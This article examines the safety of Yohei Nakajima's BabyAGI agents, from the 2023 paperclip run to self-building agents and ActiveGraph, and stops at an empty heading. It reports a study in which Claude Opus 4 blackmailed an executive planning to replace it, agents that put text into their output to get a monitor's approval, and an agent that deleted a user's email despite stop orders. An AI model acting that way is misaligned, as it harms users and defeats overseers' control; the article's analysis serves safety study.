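# Yohei Nakajima on the risks and safety of autonomous agents

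## BabyAGI and the paperclip experiment

Yohei Nakajima is a Seattle venture capitalist and a partner at the early-stage firm Untapped Capital. In spring 2023 he published BabyAGI, a short program that lets a language model set its own tasks and work through them. It was one of the first widely copied autonomous agents, programs in which a language model chooses and takes successive steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Because BabyAGI was popular, people asked Nakajima what such programs might do wrong, and he has continued to answer them in interviews and in the notes he publishes with his code.

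Nakajima has never worked as a developer. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a podcast interview recorded later in 2023, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he had played with code since high school and had always built small tools to spare himself data entry. BabyAGI was roughly his seventieth AI project. He starts most projects by asking ChatGPT for code on his phone, and he said he still did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software. When strangers began sending improvements to BabyAGI, he did not understand their code, and he let volunteers help decide what to include.

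### A to-do list that runs itself

The idea came from HustleGPT, a trend in early 2023 in which people treated ChatGPT as a co-founder, started with a hundred dollars and tried to grow it into a business. Nakajima noticed that the human partners mostly did what ChatGPT told them. He asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" and gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous startup founder. He modeled it on his own working day, in which he starts at the top of a task list, adds tasks as he finishes others, and occasionally reorders the list.

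The README of Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023), the file of explanations that accompanies the code, sets out the mechanism. The user supplies two pieces of text, an objective and a first task. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it, with the objective and some context from earlier work, to an OpenAI language model. The model returns an answer as text.
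2. It stores that answer in Pinecone, a database that can find stored texts by their similarity in meaning to a new one.
3. It sends the model a second prompt containing the objective, the task just finished, its result and the tasks still waiting. The model replies with new tasks.
4. It sends a third prompt, to which the model replies with the whole list in a new order of priority. The program then returns to step 1.

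Nakajima's code labels the three prompts an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritization agent, but one language model can answer all three. The database gives the program a memory that the model lacks, and Nakajima told Labenz that comparing new tasks with similar old ones kept the early version from repeatedly setting itself the same work. He described the system more simply to Fast Company Middle East as two ChatGPTs talking to each other, one as task manager and one as task doer, which "would just continue to do work after you press Go".

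Two features of this design matter for what Nakajima later said about risk. First, the loop runs until somebody stops it or the money runs out, since OpenAI charges for every call to its models. Nakajima's README warns that running the script continuously can lead to high usage, and asks users to run it responsibly. Second, the loop has no step at which a person approves anything. Engineers speak of a human in the loop when a person must approve or review an agent's steps or output before they take effect. The basic BabyAGI script leaves that person out, as one would expect of a program that began with the idea of removing them. A user can watch the output and interrupt the program, but it does not wait for approval.

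The published script was only 140 lines long, of which 105 were code and the rest were comments and blank lines.

### Text first, actions afterwards

When Nakajima gave the prototype the objective of building a mobile health company, it produced notes on a business model, a fundraising strategy, a hiring strategy and the competition, but it did not register a company or write to an investor. "It was all language", he told Labenz, because the program was connected only to OpenAI's model and a database. A task such as "contact ten clinics" would have produced only text about contacting clinics. LangChain is a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In a second guide, LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the program without tools makes a sensible task list but fails to deliver concrete results.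 Unlike the original, that version stops when the list is empty or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The restriction to text did not last. Kahn (2023) reported in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that by mid-April several developers, including a team from LangChain, had built versions that acted on the internet. People posted videos of BabyAGI running a sales prospecting operation. Nakajima recalled that within about a week of his release, several dozen projects had started from his framework, many of them by teams of two or three who programmed much better than he did. He also extended it himself, connecting later versions to web search, a database of companies and his firm's contact records. In October 2024 he published a self-building agent, which writes new tools (pieces of code) for itself and then runs them.

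Once agents could take actions, they could make a different kind of mistake. Kahn pointed out that a careless instruction might lead an agent to buy things or make appointments that its user never intended, and that agents able to write and run code could be used for fraud or cyberattacks. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control", though he thought that runaway bills were the most immediate danger. Neither worry about actions applied to the program as Nakajima first ran it, which matters when reading about the paperclip experiment.

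Nakajima shared his "Task-driven Autonomous Agent" on Twitter on 28 March 2023, together with an article in the style of a research paper. He had prompted GPT-4 to write the article from his code, and it included a list of risks. A friend who saw his posts came up with the name "BabyAGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and Nakajima added to his README that he did not mean to imply that his script was one. Strictly speaking, BabyAGI is the shortened version of the March agent. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its GitHub repository dates from 00:40 on 3 April in universal time, when it was still 2 April in Seattle. Kahn credited Auto-GPT as the first program of this type. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded it on 30 March, two days after Nakajima's thread but a few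 days before his repository. Nakajima claims only to have made the first popular one.

### Paperclips

The issue of danger arose from the objectives Nakajima chose for his demonstrations. His video of the AI founder spread quickly, reaching about a million views by his account, and people asked whether the program could do anything besides start companies. He told it to make the world a better place, and it began listing ways to do so, which persuaded him that it could be more than a startup founder. Next, as he remembers it, he told the agent to make as many paperclips as possible.

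The objective was a joking reference to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI told only to make paperclips uses up everything people need, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. This is a failure of outer alignment, in which the goal given to an AI is not the one people want pursued. Someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want the planet turned into them, but the instruction doesn't rule that out. In a later version, the squiggle maximizer, an AI comes out of training with a goal nobody asked for, which is to fill the universe with some worthless microscopic shape. This is a failure of inner alignment, in which the goal an AI has learned is not the one its trainers meant to give it.

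According to Nakajima, his agent first output a remark that the paperclip objective was "actually kind of dangerous", then generated a first task of creating safety protocols.

Somebody then brought the project to the attention of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Nakajima told Labenz that Yudkowsky noted the safety protocols, remarked that this was better than most big AI companies, and shared the project with his followers. The wording is Nakajima's, recalled some months later, and should not be quoted as Yudkowsky's. If the paraphrase is fair, the remark was probably at least as much a criticism of the companies as a compliment to the program. In *AI #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded that the same week saw an open letter calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and an article in Time in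 which Yudkowsky complained that the letter did not go far enough. Mowshowitz opened that issue by lamenting that people could not be kept from turning language models into agents.

The attention brought Nakajima private messages from both "doomers" and accelerationists. Doomers have a high p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Nakajima says only that the two groups sent him "opposite messages". This is plausible, since the same few lines of output could reassure one reader that the model behaved well by default and alarm another because a hobbyist could give such an objective to a program with no built-in off switch.

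### One run as evidence

The caution in the paperclip run came from the model and its training, and nothing in Nakajima's script added it. Any lesson about safety therefore applies to a particular model, so it matters which one produced the safety protocols. When Labenz asked whether the prototype came before or after GPT-4, Nakajima answered that it was before, "I think". But in his March 2023 thread he described the agent as using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, two weeks before he posted. The thread deserves more weight than a hesitant recollection half a year later. According to the README from early April, users named the model in a settings file, so the same loop could also run on a different model.

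In this run, BabyAGI put a risk assessment at the start of its plan, though nobody had asked for one. A program that read its objective literally would have started by getting wire. The model was therefore able, at least once, to connect a bare instruction with the reasons people might regret it. This is modest evidence in favour of language models on the outer alignment problem, where the old fear was that machines would follow a badly worded instruction literally.

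But paperclips were a poor choice of objective for a test. They have been the standard example in writing about dangerous AI for two decades, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet would include many discussions of them. The model's response may reflect that association rather than an assessment of the danger. Testing an equally open-ended objective without the association, such as making drawing pins or finding sales leads, would help distinguish the two explanations.

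The number of runs also matters, because language models sample their words partly at random and the same prompt can give different plans. If an agent goes wrong in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After one clean run, a failure rate as high as 95% is still compatible with the result at the usual 5% statistical threshold. Lowering that limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs in a row, and even then it applies only to objectives and conditions like those tested. One bad run would have been more informative than one clean run, because it would have proved that the failure can happen.

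The design of the loop gives another reason for doubt. The program would treat "Create safety protocols" like any other task, storing the model's protocols in the database and moving on. Every round, it puts the objective of making as many paperclips as possible, word for word, into the execution and task creation prompts, but it includes the protocols only if the search picks them up as relevant to a later task. No code checks new tasks against the protocols, so an agent built this way can write an excellent safety policy and soon ignore it without any malfunction.

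Since the first version could only write text, it had no way to break its own rules. Nakajima's result was closer to a model's answer to a question about paperclips than to the behavior of a machine with a factory. Researchers have since studied the difference between the two. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) concludes that good answers from a model are poor evidence of how an agent built on it will behave once it has tools.

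The run provides no evidence about inner alignment. A model that had learned to care about people's safety would probably have begun with safety protocols, but so would a model that had only learned that its trainers reward that kind of text. Because the first task only involved producing text, the two models would look the same.

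## The risks named in the 2023 write-up

Nakajima's released code carries only a short warning, but the article he published with the first agent discusses danger at much greater length. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* (2023) begins with an overview of the system and some future improvements, then lists five key risks, two worst-case scenarios and three safety measures.

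### Who wrote it

According to a note above the abstract, GPT-4 wrote the article from the code. Nakajima added in his Twitter thread that he had adjusted the output with many prompts. A few weeks later, in a conference interview, Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, he said that his demonstration had become popular and he needed a research paper, so he "threw the code into a research paper".

Nakajima chose to publish the risks, together with the advice that people should know them before experimenting, but the wording is not good evidence of what he thought. A sentence about inner alignment in the article doesn't show that he worried about inner alignment in March 2023, or that he had heard of it before. Research papers usually discuss their limitations, and a model asked to write one will tend to include them.

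The worst cases look more deliberate, because nothing in a script that manages a to-do list would lead a model to paperclips. The passage on the squiggle maximizer also follows the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* very closely, down to the "paperclip-shaped" molecular squiggles. An older version of the entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), describes an AI that collects ordinary paperclips. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model probably got the newer wording from a prompt. If so, Nakajima or somebody helping him found the entry and had GPT-4 apply it to his agent, which would be better evidence of his interest in the subject than any sentence in the article.

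### The five risks

The first risk in the write-up is to data privacy. The agent sends its tasks to OpenAI and stores the results with Pinecone, so anything confidential in an objective ends up with two outside companies. The second is that GPT-4 may generate biased or harmful content.

The other risks concern an agent that does its job badly. The agent depends on the model's accuracy, and a wrong answer can do more damage than in a chat because the agent bases its next tasks on it. If each step depends on the one before and is right 95% of the time, a 20-step run is entirely correct only about 36% of the time. The agent may also create tasks faster than it completes them, or misjudge priorities and neglect essential tasks. The article proposes better sequencing of tasks, interim milestones and regular updates to the priorities to address these problems.

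As a description of the software, the list is sensible, and users soon ran into several of the risks on it. But none of the five risks covers a user who means harm, or an agent that does something its user never wanted, such as overwriting a file. An agent can do this if it is connected to outside tools, as the one in the write-up was. Nakajima told Arize AI that the agent used LangChain and that he had also connected it to Zapier, a service that links web applications, so that it could search the web and add to files. He removed all of this before releasing BabyAGI.

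### What an unattended queue costs

The risk of overload is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the list starts with one task and the model adds n new tasks for every task it finishes. Each cycle then removes one task and adds n, so the number waiting after t cycles is

1 + t(n − 1).

With n = 3, the program has finished 100 tasks after 100 cycles, but 201 are waiting, more than when it started. It has made 300 calls to the model by then, one each for executing, creating and reordering tasks in every cycle.

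OpenAI's launch price for GPT-4 was $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. If a task takes up 15 tokens, each prompt contains 500 tokens besides the list, and each execution call returns 500 tokens, the 100 cycles cost about $26. About $18 of this is for the list itself, because the model reads it twice and writes it out once in every cycle. This part of the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles, until the list no longer fits. The standard GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens of prompt and output together, and under these assumptions the reordering call exceeds that limit after 127 cycles.

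An agent that adds exactly one task for each one it finishes costs only about 8 cents per cycle, but its task list never empties, so it can run indefinitely. At one cycle a minute, it would cost about $111 a day, which makes this less noticeable failure the more expensive one for somebody who starts the script and forgets about it.

Nakajima told Arize AI that the prioritization agent began as a tool for deleting duplicates, because the program kept creating the same tasks. Deleting them shortens the queue. The search through past tasks was also meant to reduce repetition, though he called that problem "absolutely not solved".

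Cost was the only operating risk he carried over into the README of *babyagi*, which warns about the cost of running continuously but gives no figure and no advice on setting a limit. When Fortune asked about such bills in April 2023, he said that people should understand the costs of any service they use, and added, "We communicate this risk clearly, and urge others to do the same." That is a fair description of how the README treats costs. Kahn printed the statement right after the paragraph on bills and before discussing cyberattacks and fraud, so it shouldn't be read as Nakajima's answer on those.

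The price also unintentionally discouraged use, since few people will pay for an agent that achieves nothing. Nathan Benaich, another investor, told Kahn that agents might in future run on free open-source models as capable as GPT-4. DemandSphere's *BabyAGI initial thoughts* already mentions building the loop on Llama.cpp, a program for running open models on one's own computer. A user who does that no longer gets a bill from OpenAI, so the README's warning matters much less.

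### Paperclips and squiggles

The worst cases in the write-up are the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer. GPT-4's text retells each story up to the end of humanity, then describes a smaller version for an agent working through a to-do list. An agent that fixed on one task and disregarded everything else might deplete resources, lose money or cause "other negative consequences". The smaller version is the realistic one, because the program could do little more than write text and run up charges.

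The article credits the paperclip story to Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is defensible but leaves out Nick Bostrom, who published the example twenty years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The machine in Bostrom's example also resists any attempt to change its goal. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's reference entry shows that editors moved the credit from Bostrom's paper to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and then to a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list.

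The write-up makes a more serious slip with the squiggles. It says the AI was "programmed" to maximize them, but in the Alignment Forum's version of the story, nobody gave the AI that goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he originally meant the same about the paperclips. The write-up correctly defines outer and inner alignment a few lines later, but its squiggle story describes a machine that faithfully carries out a bad instruction, which is again an outer alignment problem.

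The slip matters because the two dangers call for different remedies. The article recommends "clear and appropriate constraints" on the tasks an agent creates, which makes sense if the danger is a bad instruction. But if the AI has acquired a goal of its own, it may just work around any added constraints.

### Why alignment researchers doubt lists of constraints

Many alignment researchers expect such lists to fail even for an AI that pursues the goal it was given. They call the problem "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of an Alignment Forum article. The problem arises when an agent searches all the plans open to it and picks the one that scores highest on its goal. If its designers forbid that plan and everything they consider similar, the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, which is often a close variant that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. For example,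 an early proposal for AI was to have it maximize human happiness. If such an AI chose to give people heroin and its designers prohibited heroin, another drug would do almost as well. Similarly, a sales agent forbidden to email more than a hundred strangers at once could still email ninety-nine at once, again and again.

The argument applies only to an agent that chooses its actions by their consequences and lacks a complete grasp of what people value. The range of possible plans must also be too rich for anyone to check every plan similar to a forbidden one, as it is in business but not in tic-tac-toe. An agent that fully grasped what people value would need only the instruction to pursue the goal without doing anything bad. The write-up calls for constraints "that align with human values", but achieving that alignment is most of the unsolved problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy* favours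 the reverse approach, in which people approve certain kinds of plan and the agent stays within them.

BabyAGI met the first condition only loosely. It asked a language model for some plausible next tasks rather than searching for the plan that would make the most paperclips, so some people thought the worry was overdone. In the comments under *On AutoGPT*, an article on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that agents built on language models are easy to align, at least on the surface. If told to make money selling shoes and also to make the world a better place, the reader said, they will try to do both. A second reader objected that this good behavior came from expensive training, which further training could undo. *Chaining the evil genie why outer AI safety is probably easy* also sides with the newcomer who wants to add constraints to the goal. These optimists probably had the stronger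 argument about the agents of 2023. The older worry becomes more serious as developers train agents by rewarding finished tasks, since that teaches an agent to look for whatever scores well.

### A second model as the guard

The write-up's main safeguard is a "security and safety agent", which would check that the system's inputs and outputs meet ethical and safety guidelines. It appears first among the future improvements, again as the remedy for harmful content, and once more at the head of the safety measures. The write-up does not state the guidelines, and the script that Nakajima released in April had no such agent and no prompt for checking anything.

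Handing the checking to another model is an obvious idea with some merit. People are slow, and a program that makes 300 calls in an afternoon will wear out anyone who has to read them all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper covered in the newsletter Import AI (2026), treats this as a general bottleneck, because the cost of automating work falls exponentially while human biology limits how cheaply people can verify it.

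One reader of *On AutoGPT* described an assistant that is asked to end cancer and kills all life on Earth, then asked GPT-3 four times whether the assistant had satisfied the request. The reader counted two of the answers as a technical yes. Another reader put the question to GPT-4 and got four answers that condemned the killing but mostly conceded that it technically satisfied the request. When that reader told GPT-4 to reduce each answer to a yes or a no, all four were no. The first reader took this as tentative good news but cautioned that a different phrasing might change the result. The disaster the first reader imagined was an agent whose log fills up with warnings while the component that chooses its next step uses only the goal.

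So a safety agent must run continuously and be able to stop the loop. In the example above, checking the input and output of every call would add 600 calls to the original 300.

The guard's errors also have to differ from those of the model it guards. If the worker takes a harmful step 1% of the time and the guard overlooks 10% of harmful steps, one step in a thousand gets through. But when both are GPT-4, the guard will often miss the same harmful steps as the worker. If it overlooks 80% of them, eight steps in a thousand get through and the guard achieves very little. In 2025 experiments, researchers who study models that monitor other models found that monitors caught many sabotage attempts, but that a capable agent that had information about its monitor could put text into its own output that led the monitor to approve it. Most of these researchers would still use a monitor, but as one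 layer among several, and they measure how often it fails when the agent is working against it.

### The missing person

The remaining safety measure in the write-up is to monitor the system's behavior continuously and adjust its objectives in response. The write-up does not specify who does the monitoring, and it never recommends that a person approve a step before the agent takes it. Watching an agent is a weaker protection than approving its steps. Futurism's *Safety Last* describes an AI safety specialist named Yue who watched the agent OpenClaw delete her email in 2026. She typed several orders to stop, which had no effect, and finally had to run to the computer it was working on.

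Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and treat the absence of human control as the central problem. They argue that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent, so nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The write-up instead treats autonomy as the achievement and looks for safeguards that leave it intact.

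Nakajima's advice was more cautious than the article he had published. When Arize AI asked him how to keep track of autonomous agents, he said that letting the computer decide what to do obviously raises the risk, especially once it can do things like send money. He told developers to keep a human in the loop while testing, and to remove that person only when they had enough confidence in the agent and had set up monitors to catch errors. He said he hoped that by then they had thought of all the errors it could run into.

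## Human supervision of agents that write their own tools

In 2023, Nakajima advised keeping a person in the loop until the developer had enough confidence in the agent. This leaves open how a developer should gain that confidence, a question that became harder in 2024, when Nakajima began publishing self-building agents. Each tool such an agent writes changes what it can do, so it may be rather different from the agent the developer tested a few days earlier.

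### Four levels of self-building

Nakajima spoke about this problem on 7 November 2024 at the AI Unconference, run by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. *5 top takeaways from the 2024 AI Unconference* (Chen and Gupta, 2024) reports that he distinguished four levels of autonomy. Foundation Capital's 2025 article *The paradox of self-building agents* explains the upper levels with the example of a parser, which is code that reads data in a particular format. Suppose a user gives an agent a file that none of its tools can read.

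- **Level 0, fixed tools.** The agent has only the tools its developer supplied, so it cannot read the file.
- **Level 1, tools on request.** The user tells the agent to write a parser. The agent keeps it for later use.
- **Level 2, tools on need.** The agent finds that it has no suitable tool, writes a parser and runs it, though nobody asked for one.
- **Level 3, tools in anticipation.** The agent predicts that the data will soon arrive as a live stream, and writes the code for that before anyone needs it. It may also rework its own design.

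These levels describe who takes the initiative, not who gives approval. Nakajima compared Level 1 to an intern asking permission, but in Foundation Capital's description the user does the asking. An agent at either level could run its new parser unread or wait until a person had read it. Supervision still gets harder at higher levels, because at Level 1 the user at least knows that a new tool exists, while at Level 3 the agent may have a tool ready before there is any task to judge it by.

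Nakajima had already published code for the upper levels. BabyAGI 2, his autumn 2024 framework for storing and running functions, includes an experimental feature close to Level 3. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, the feature takes a description of a user, such as a salesperson, invents tasks that person might want done, and writes functions to do them. BabyAGI 2o, which followed in October, works at Level 2.

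### Starting with work that can go wrong

Foundation Capital credits Nakajima with the idea of addressing the risks of such agents by building constrained systems and trusting them gradually. A developer might start an agent on low-risk tasks, such as collecting text from websites, and let it move towards financial decisions as it proves reliable, with strict limits and human oversight throughout. The wording is Foundation Capital's, and Chen and Gupta had already given almost the same advice a month after the talk without attributing it to him.

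The article also recommends spending caps and extra authentication for payments. It describes "rogue agents" such as one that is told to make a company more efficient and starts monitoring the staff. The article makes these points itself and does not attribute them to Nakajima.

The general idea does fit what he said elsewhere. In his 2023 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he advised people to try AI first on work they wished they had time for, and to leave alone the critical work that a person already does well. His example was preparing for calls with large companies. He had an agent research a company's business units and suggest three uses of language models for each, which produced 21 ideas for a company with seven units. Just before the call, he glanced through the ideas, skipped the weak ones and picked three to five to discuss. Writing the prompt took him ten seconds and reviewing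 the ideas took thirty, compared with fifteen minutes to do the research himself.

Reviewing 21 ideas in thirty seconds leaves less than a second and a half for each. That is enough here because Nakajima knows the subject, a bad idea does no harm if he doesn't mention it, and a missing one leaves him no worse off than before. Reviewing code that quickly would not work. For sales emails, where a mistake reaches somebody else, he suggested a spreadsheet in which a person ticks a box before each message goes out. He wrote his outreach emails himself, though mainly because short personal ones worked best.

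Nakajima's next well-known agent posted on social media in 2024 and 2025 for Pippin the Unicorn, a cartoon character. Traders had attached a cryptocurrency to Pippin, so a careless post could affect strangers' money.

### What BabyAGI 2o leaves to the user

Nakajima's (2024) program BabyAGI 2o is short enough to compare with this advice line by line. The user enters a task, and the program sends it to a language model with descriptions of three tools. One creates or updates a tool, one installs a Python package, and one marks the task as complete. The model's reply names a tool, the program runs it and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats.

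When the model writes a new tool, the program prints the code on the screen and immediately runs it, without an approval step. Any commands outside a function definition take effect as soon as the agent creates the tool, even if the agent never uses it, so a person who wanted to vet tools would have to step in before the agent creates them.

The new code runs in the same process as the agent. It can do whatever the user's account can do, such as reading files or using the network, and it can also alter the agent. If the model happened to name a new tool "call_tool", that tool would overwrite the function that runs all the other tools.

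Packages also install automatically, with no list of permitted ones. Installing a Python package can run its author's code. The Python Package Index, the usual source, warns on its page for *babyagi* that it is "not a service for auditing" packages.

BabyAGI 2o's handling of passwords is harder to reconcile with gradual trust. The program searches the user's settings for anything that looks like a key to an outside service, lists the names in the prompt, and instructs the model to prioritize tools that use those keys. The prompt contains only the names, but code the model writes can read all the keys themselves. A cautious developer would give the model one key at a time, starting with the least dangerous.

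The prompt also tells the model not to ask for user input "until you find it absolutely necessary", but the program itself reads nothing the user types after the opening task. Any question in the model's reply therefore goes unanswered, and the model can get user input only by writing a tool that requests it.

The loop stops after 50 rounds, or earlier if the model marks the task as complete. This is a clear improvement on the original BabyAGI, which had no limit. But one round can contain several tool calls, and nothing limits the time or money each call may take. A tool with an endless loop would hang the program in the first round. Generated code could also call the agent's main function, which would start a new count of 50 rounds.

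Nakajima warns in his README that the program installs software and runs code from a language model, and he asks people to use a safe environment and be careful about what they request. He says he tests it on Replit, a service that runs code on its own servers. He also included a settings file for a development container, which would keep the agent away from most of a user's files, but the README doesn't mention that file. The README recommends a Python virtual environment, which keeps packages separate but doesn't confine the code. Even a good container protects only the computer, so an agent inside it that has the key to an email account can still send emails.

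Nakajima calls BabyAGI 2o an experimental exploration, and the README of BabyAGI 2 includes the phrase "Not meant for production use." These labels are honest, and a demonstration of the simplest self-building agent can reasonably leave things out. But asking the user for approval before creating a tool or installing a package would have taken only a few more lines of code.

It is less clear how much that would have helped. Nakajima told Labenz that he didn't like reading other people's code, and many people who want an agent to program for them would find it even harder. If they can't read Python, their approval of a Python function offers almost no protection.

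### Approval, logs and limits in ActiveGraph

Nakajima's work in 2026 addresses most of these gaps. ActiveGraph, which he also calls BabyAGI 4, is a log-based framework for running agents. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous in conventional designs because it is "invisible and irreversible". In BabyAGI 2o, for example, a new version of a tool replaces the old one, and all the tools disappear when the program ends.

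ActiveGraph records every action, including changes to the agent's own rules, in a log that the agent can add to but not edit. It works out the agent's current state from this log, so a developer can reconstruct the agent as it was before a bad change, or branch off a copy at that point and compare it with the original. BabyAGI 2 already logged the inputs, outputs and errors of each function call, which helped developers find out what the agent did. In 2026, ActiveGraph also let them use the log to restore the agent.

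The framework also sets a budget for each run that caps model calls, elapsed time and cost, among other things. Nakajima's paper calls the budget "a blunt instrument", but it would have stopped the runaway bills that he only warned about in his 2023 README. The release notes on PyPI list budgets and policies in the first version.

Policies determine which changes need permission. *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)* (2026), a written summary of one of Nakajima's talks, gives the example of an agent that may add a source article automatically but needs human approval to edit a prompt. The agent can propose a protected change but can't make it without permission. Nakajima's own research agent asks him before it runs experiments. He reported that when it found an error in its code, it asked permission to fix it, and he merged the correction himself.

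Logging and rollback can't undo an action in the outside world, as Nakajima's paper acknowledges. The log records a payment only after the money has gone, and rolling back restores the agent's state but not the bank balance. Approval before the action therefore matters most for financial tasks, which are among the last tasks an agent would be given under gradual trust.

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, tries a different kind of supervision, in which tests take the place of the reviewer. The experiment used an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A program works out why the agent got some questions wrong, and a language model writes a change to one permitted part of it. The change must then pass these checks:

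1. An automatic inspection of the code, which allows only certain imports and limits the length of any text added to the prompt.
2. A trial run in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
3. A test on the questions that prompted the change, where it must reduce the kind of error it was meant to fix without making the overall score worse.
4. A test on separate questions, where the score must not fall.

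The program adopts any change that passes, without human approval. The experiment was run in five versions, each with a different random split of the questions. Accuracy on the separate questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four versions and by 1 point in the other. Nakajima concludes that the last check was too lenient, since it accepts changes that bring no improvement.

Tests like these suit a supervisor who can't read code, but they catch only what they measure, which here is whether the answers are correct. A change that improved the answers but also did something the agent's owner would object to would pass, unless the code inspection happened to exclude it.

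### How far a good record goes

The case for gradual trust is partly about cost. If an agent fails in a share p of its tasks and a failure costs S dollars, the expected loss is pS per task. A developer who will accept an expected loss of L dollars therefore needs p to be at most L/S. By the same reasoning as for the paperclip run, establishing this at the usual 5% threshold takes about

n = 3S/L

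clean tasks in a row. With L at one dollar, an agent that can lose $10 at a time needs about 30 clean tasks, and one that can lose $10,000 needs about 30,000. Starting small is sensible, because early failures are cheap and frequent ones show up quickly. But trust earned on small tasks doesn't stretch far, and hardly anyone will sit through 30,000 trials. A spending cap is quicker, since it lowers S at once. So the caps in Foundation Capital's article are doing much of the work that its language of trust suggests the agent's record will do.

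A trial period is also much better at catching bad agents than at certifying good ones. Suppose one agent fakes its results in 60% of tasks and another in 1%. A trial would expose the first almost immediately, because its chance of completing five tasks in a row without faking a result is about 1%. The second would get through 50 tasks without faking anything about three times in five, and would then fake about ten results in the next thousand tasks.

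An agent's track record applies only to the model it was using. In BabyAGI 2o, the user can change the model in a few seconds and keep the rest of the agent. The comparison with an intern fails here, because an intern who has earned some trust remains the same person.

The arithmetic also holds only if later tasks resemble earlier ones, but extending trust gradually means deliberately giving an agent tasks that don't. Yue, the safety specialist whose agent deleted her email in 2026, had extended trust in much this way. By her account, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested deletions and waited for her approval. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working memory, and it lost the instruction to wait. The test inbox was too small to cause this failure, so it could not have revealed it.

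*Regimes* contains a milder example, in which one set of changes raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the questions used to develop them but by only 4 points on separate questions from the same collection. The changes had been fitted to the development questions, without any bad intent. A developer's confidence in an agent might likewise fit only the kind of work they have watched it do.

An agent may also behave differently when it thinks someone is watching. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in a simulated company where an executive planned to replace them, and gave them information they could use to blackmail the executive. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being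 tested. The scenario was contrived, the model is now old, and the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached. Even so, the gap is a serious problem for any trial period, because an agent may recognize the trial as a test and behave better than it would afterward.

A defender of gradual trust can argue that an agent's good conduct doesn't have to carry over perfectly to new tasks if the developer restores close supervision each time the agent is allowed to do more. I think this is the best reading of the advice credited to Nakajima, which keeps human oversight at every stage.

 

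People tend to relax their supervision as they gain experience with an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving steps to watching them, though watching did not prevent the loss of Yue's email.

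### Less autonomy instead of more trust

Mitchell and her colleagues, who research AI ethics, oppose the last step in this progression, fully autonomous agents. Their 2025 paper ranks systems by how much control people give up, and its highest level is a system that writes and runs its own code. By that standard, Nakajima's 174-line program is a fully autonomous agent.

Their argument applies most strongly to mistakes that must not happen even once. They recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people discovered the error by checking other sources. A long record without errors by the computers would not have justified removing those people. For an agent that collects headlines, the same rule looks excessive, and Nakajima's approach of matching supervision to the stakes seems better. His position is also closer to theirs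 in the 2024 advice, which keeps human oversight, than it was in 2023, when he told Arize AI that he expected developers to remove the person eventually.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, but would have no goals of its own. It could also guard an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high. In BabyAGI 2o, this check would belong just before the program runs a new tool. It would help most where the human supervisor can't read the code, provided that the Scientist AI's estimates were reliable for new kinds of tools.

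Nakajima made BabyAGI, an agent, by putting a model that only answered prompts into a loop, and somebody could do the same with a Scientist AI. Keeping a Scientist AI non-agentic would therefore depend on who had access to it and what they were allowed to build around it.

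## Open release, misuse and the pace of AI

Nakajima wanted everybody to have access to his agents. In July 2023, he argued for this on safety grounds on Zero Knowledge, a podcast about cryptography. He said that after the paperclip run, he received messages suggesting he was building things that would destroy the world. After talking to people on both sides, he concluded that building agents in public and "learning together" was obviously safer than "people privately building really powerful stuff with no oversight".

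In the same interview, Nakajima attributed the agent's safety protocols in the paperclip run to how much people had already discussed paperclips. He also remembered joking, when he shared the result, that his AI was handling safety better than the safety researchers. In October he credited a very similar remark to Yudkowsky, so he may have confused Yudkowsky's remark with his own.

### Safety and marketing

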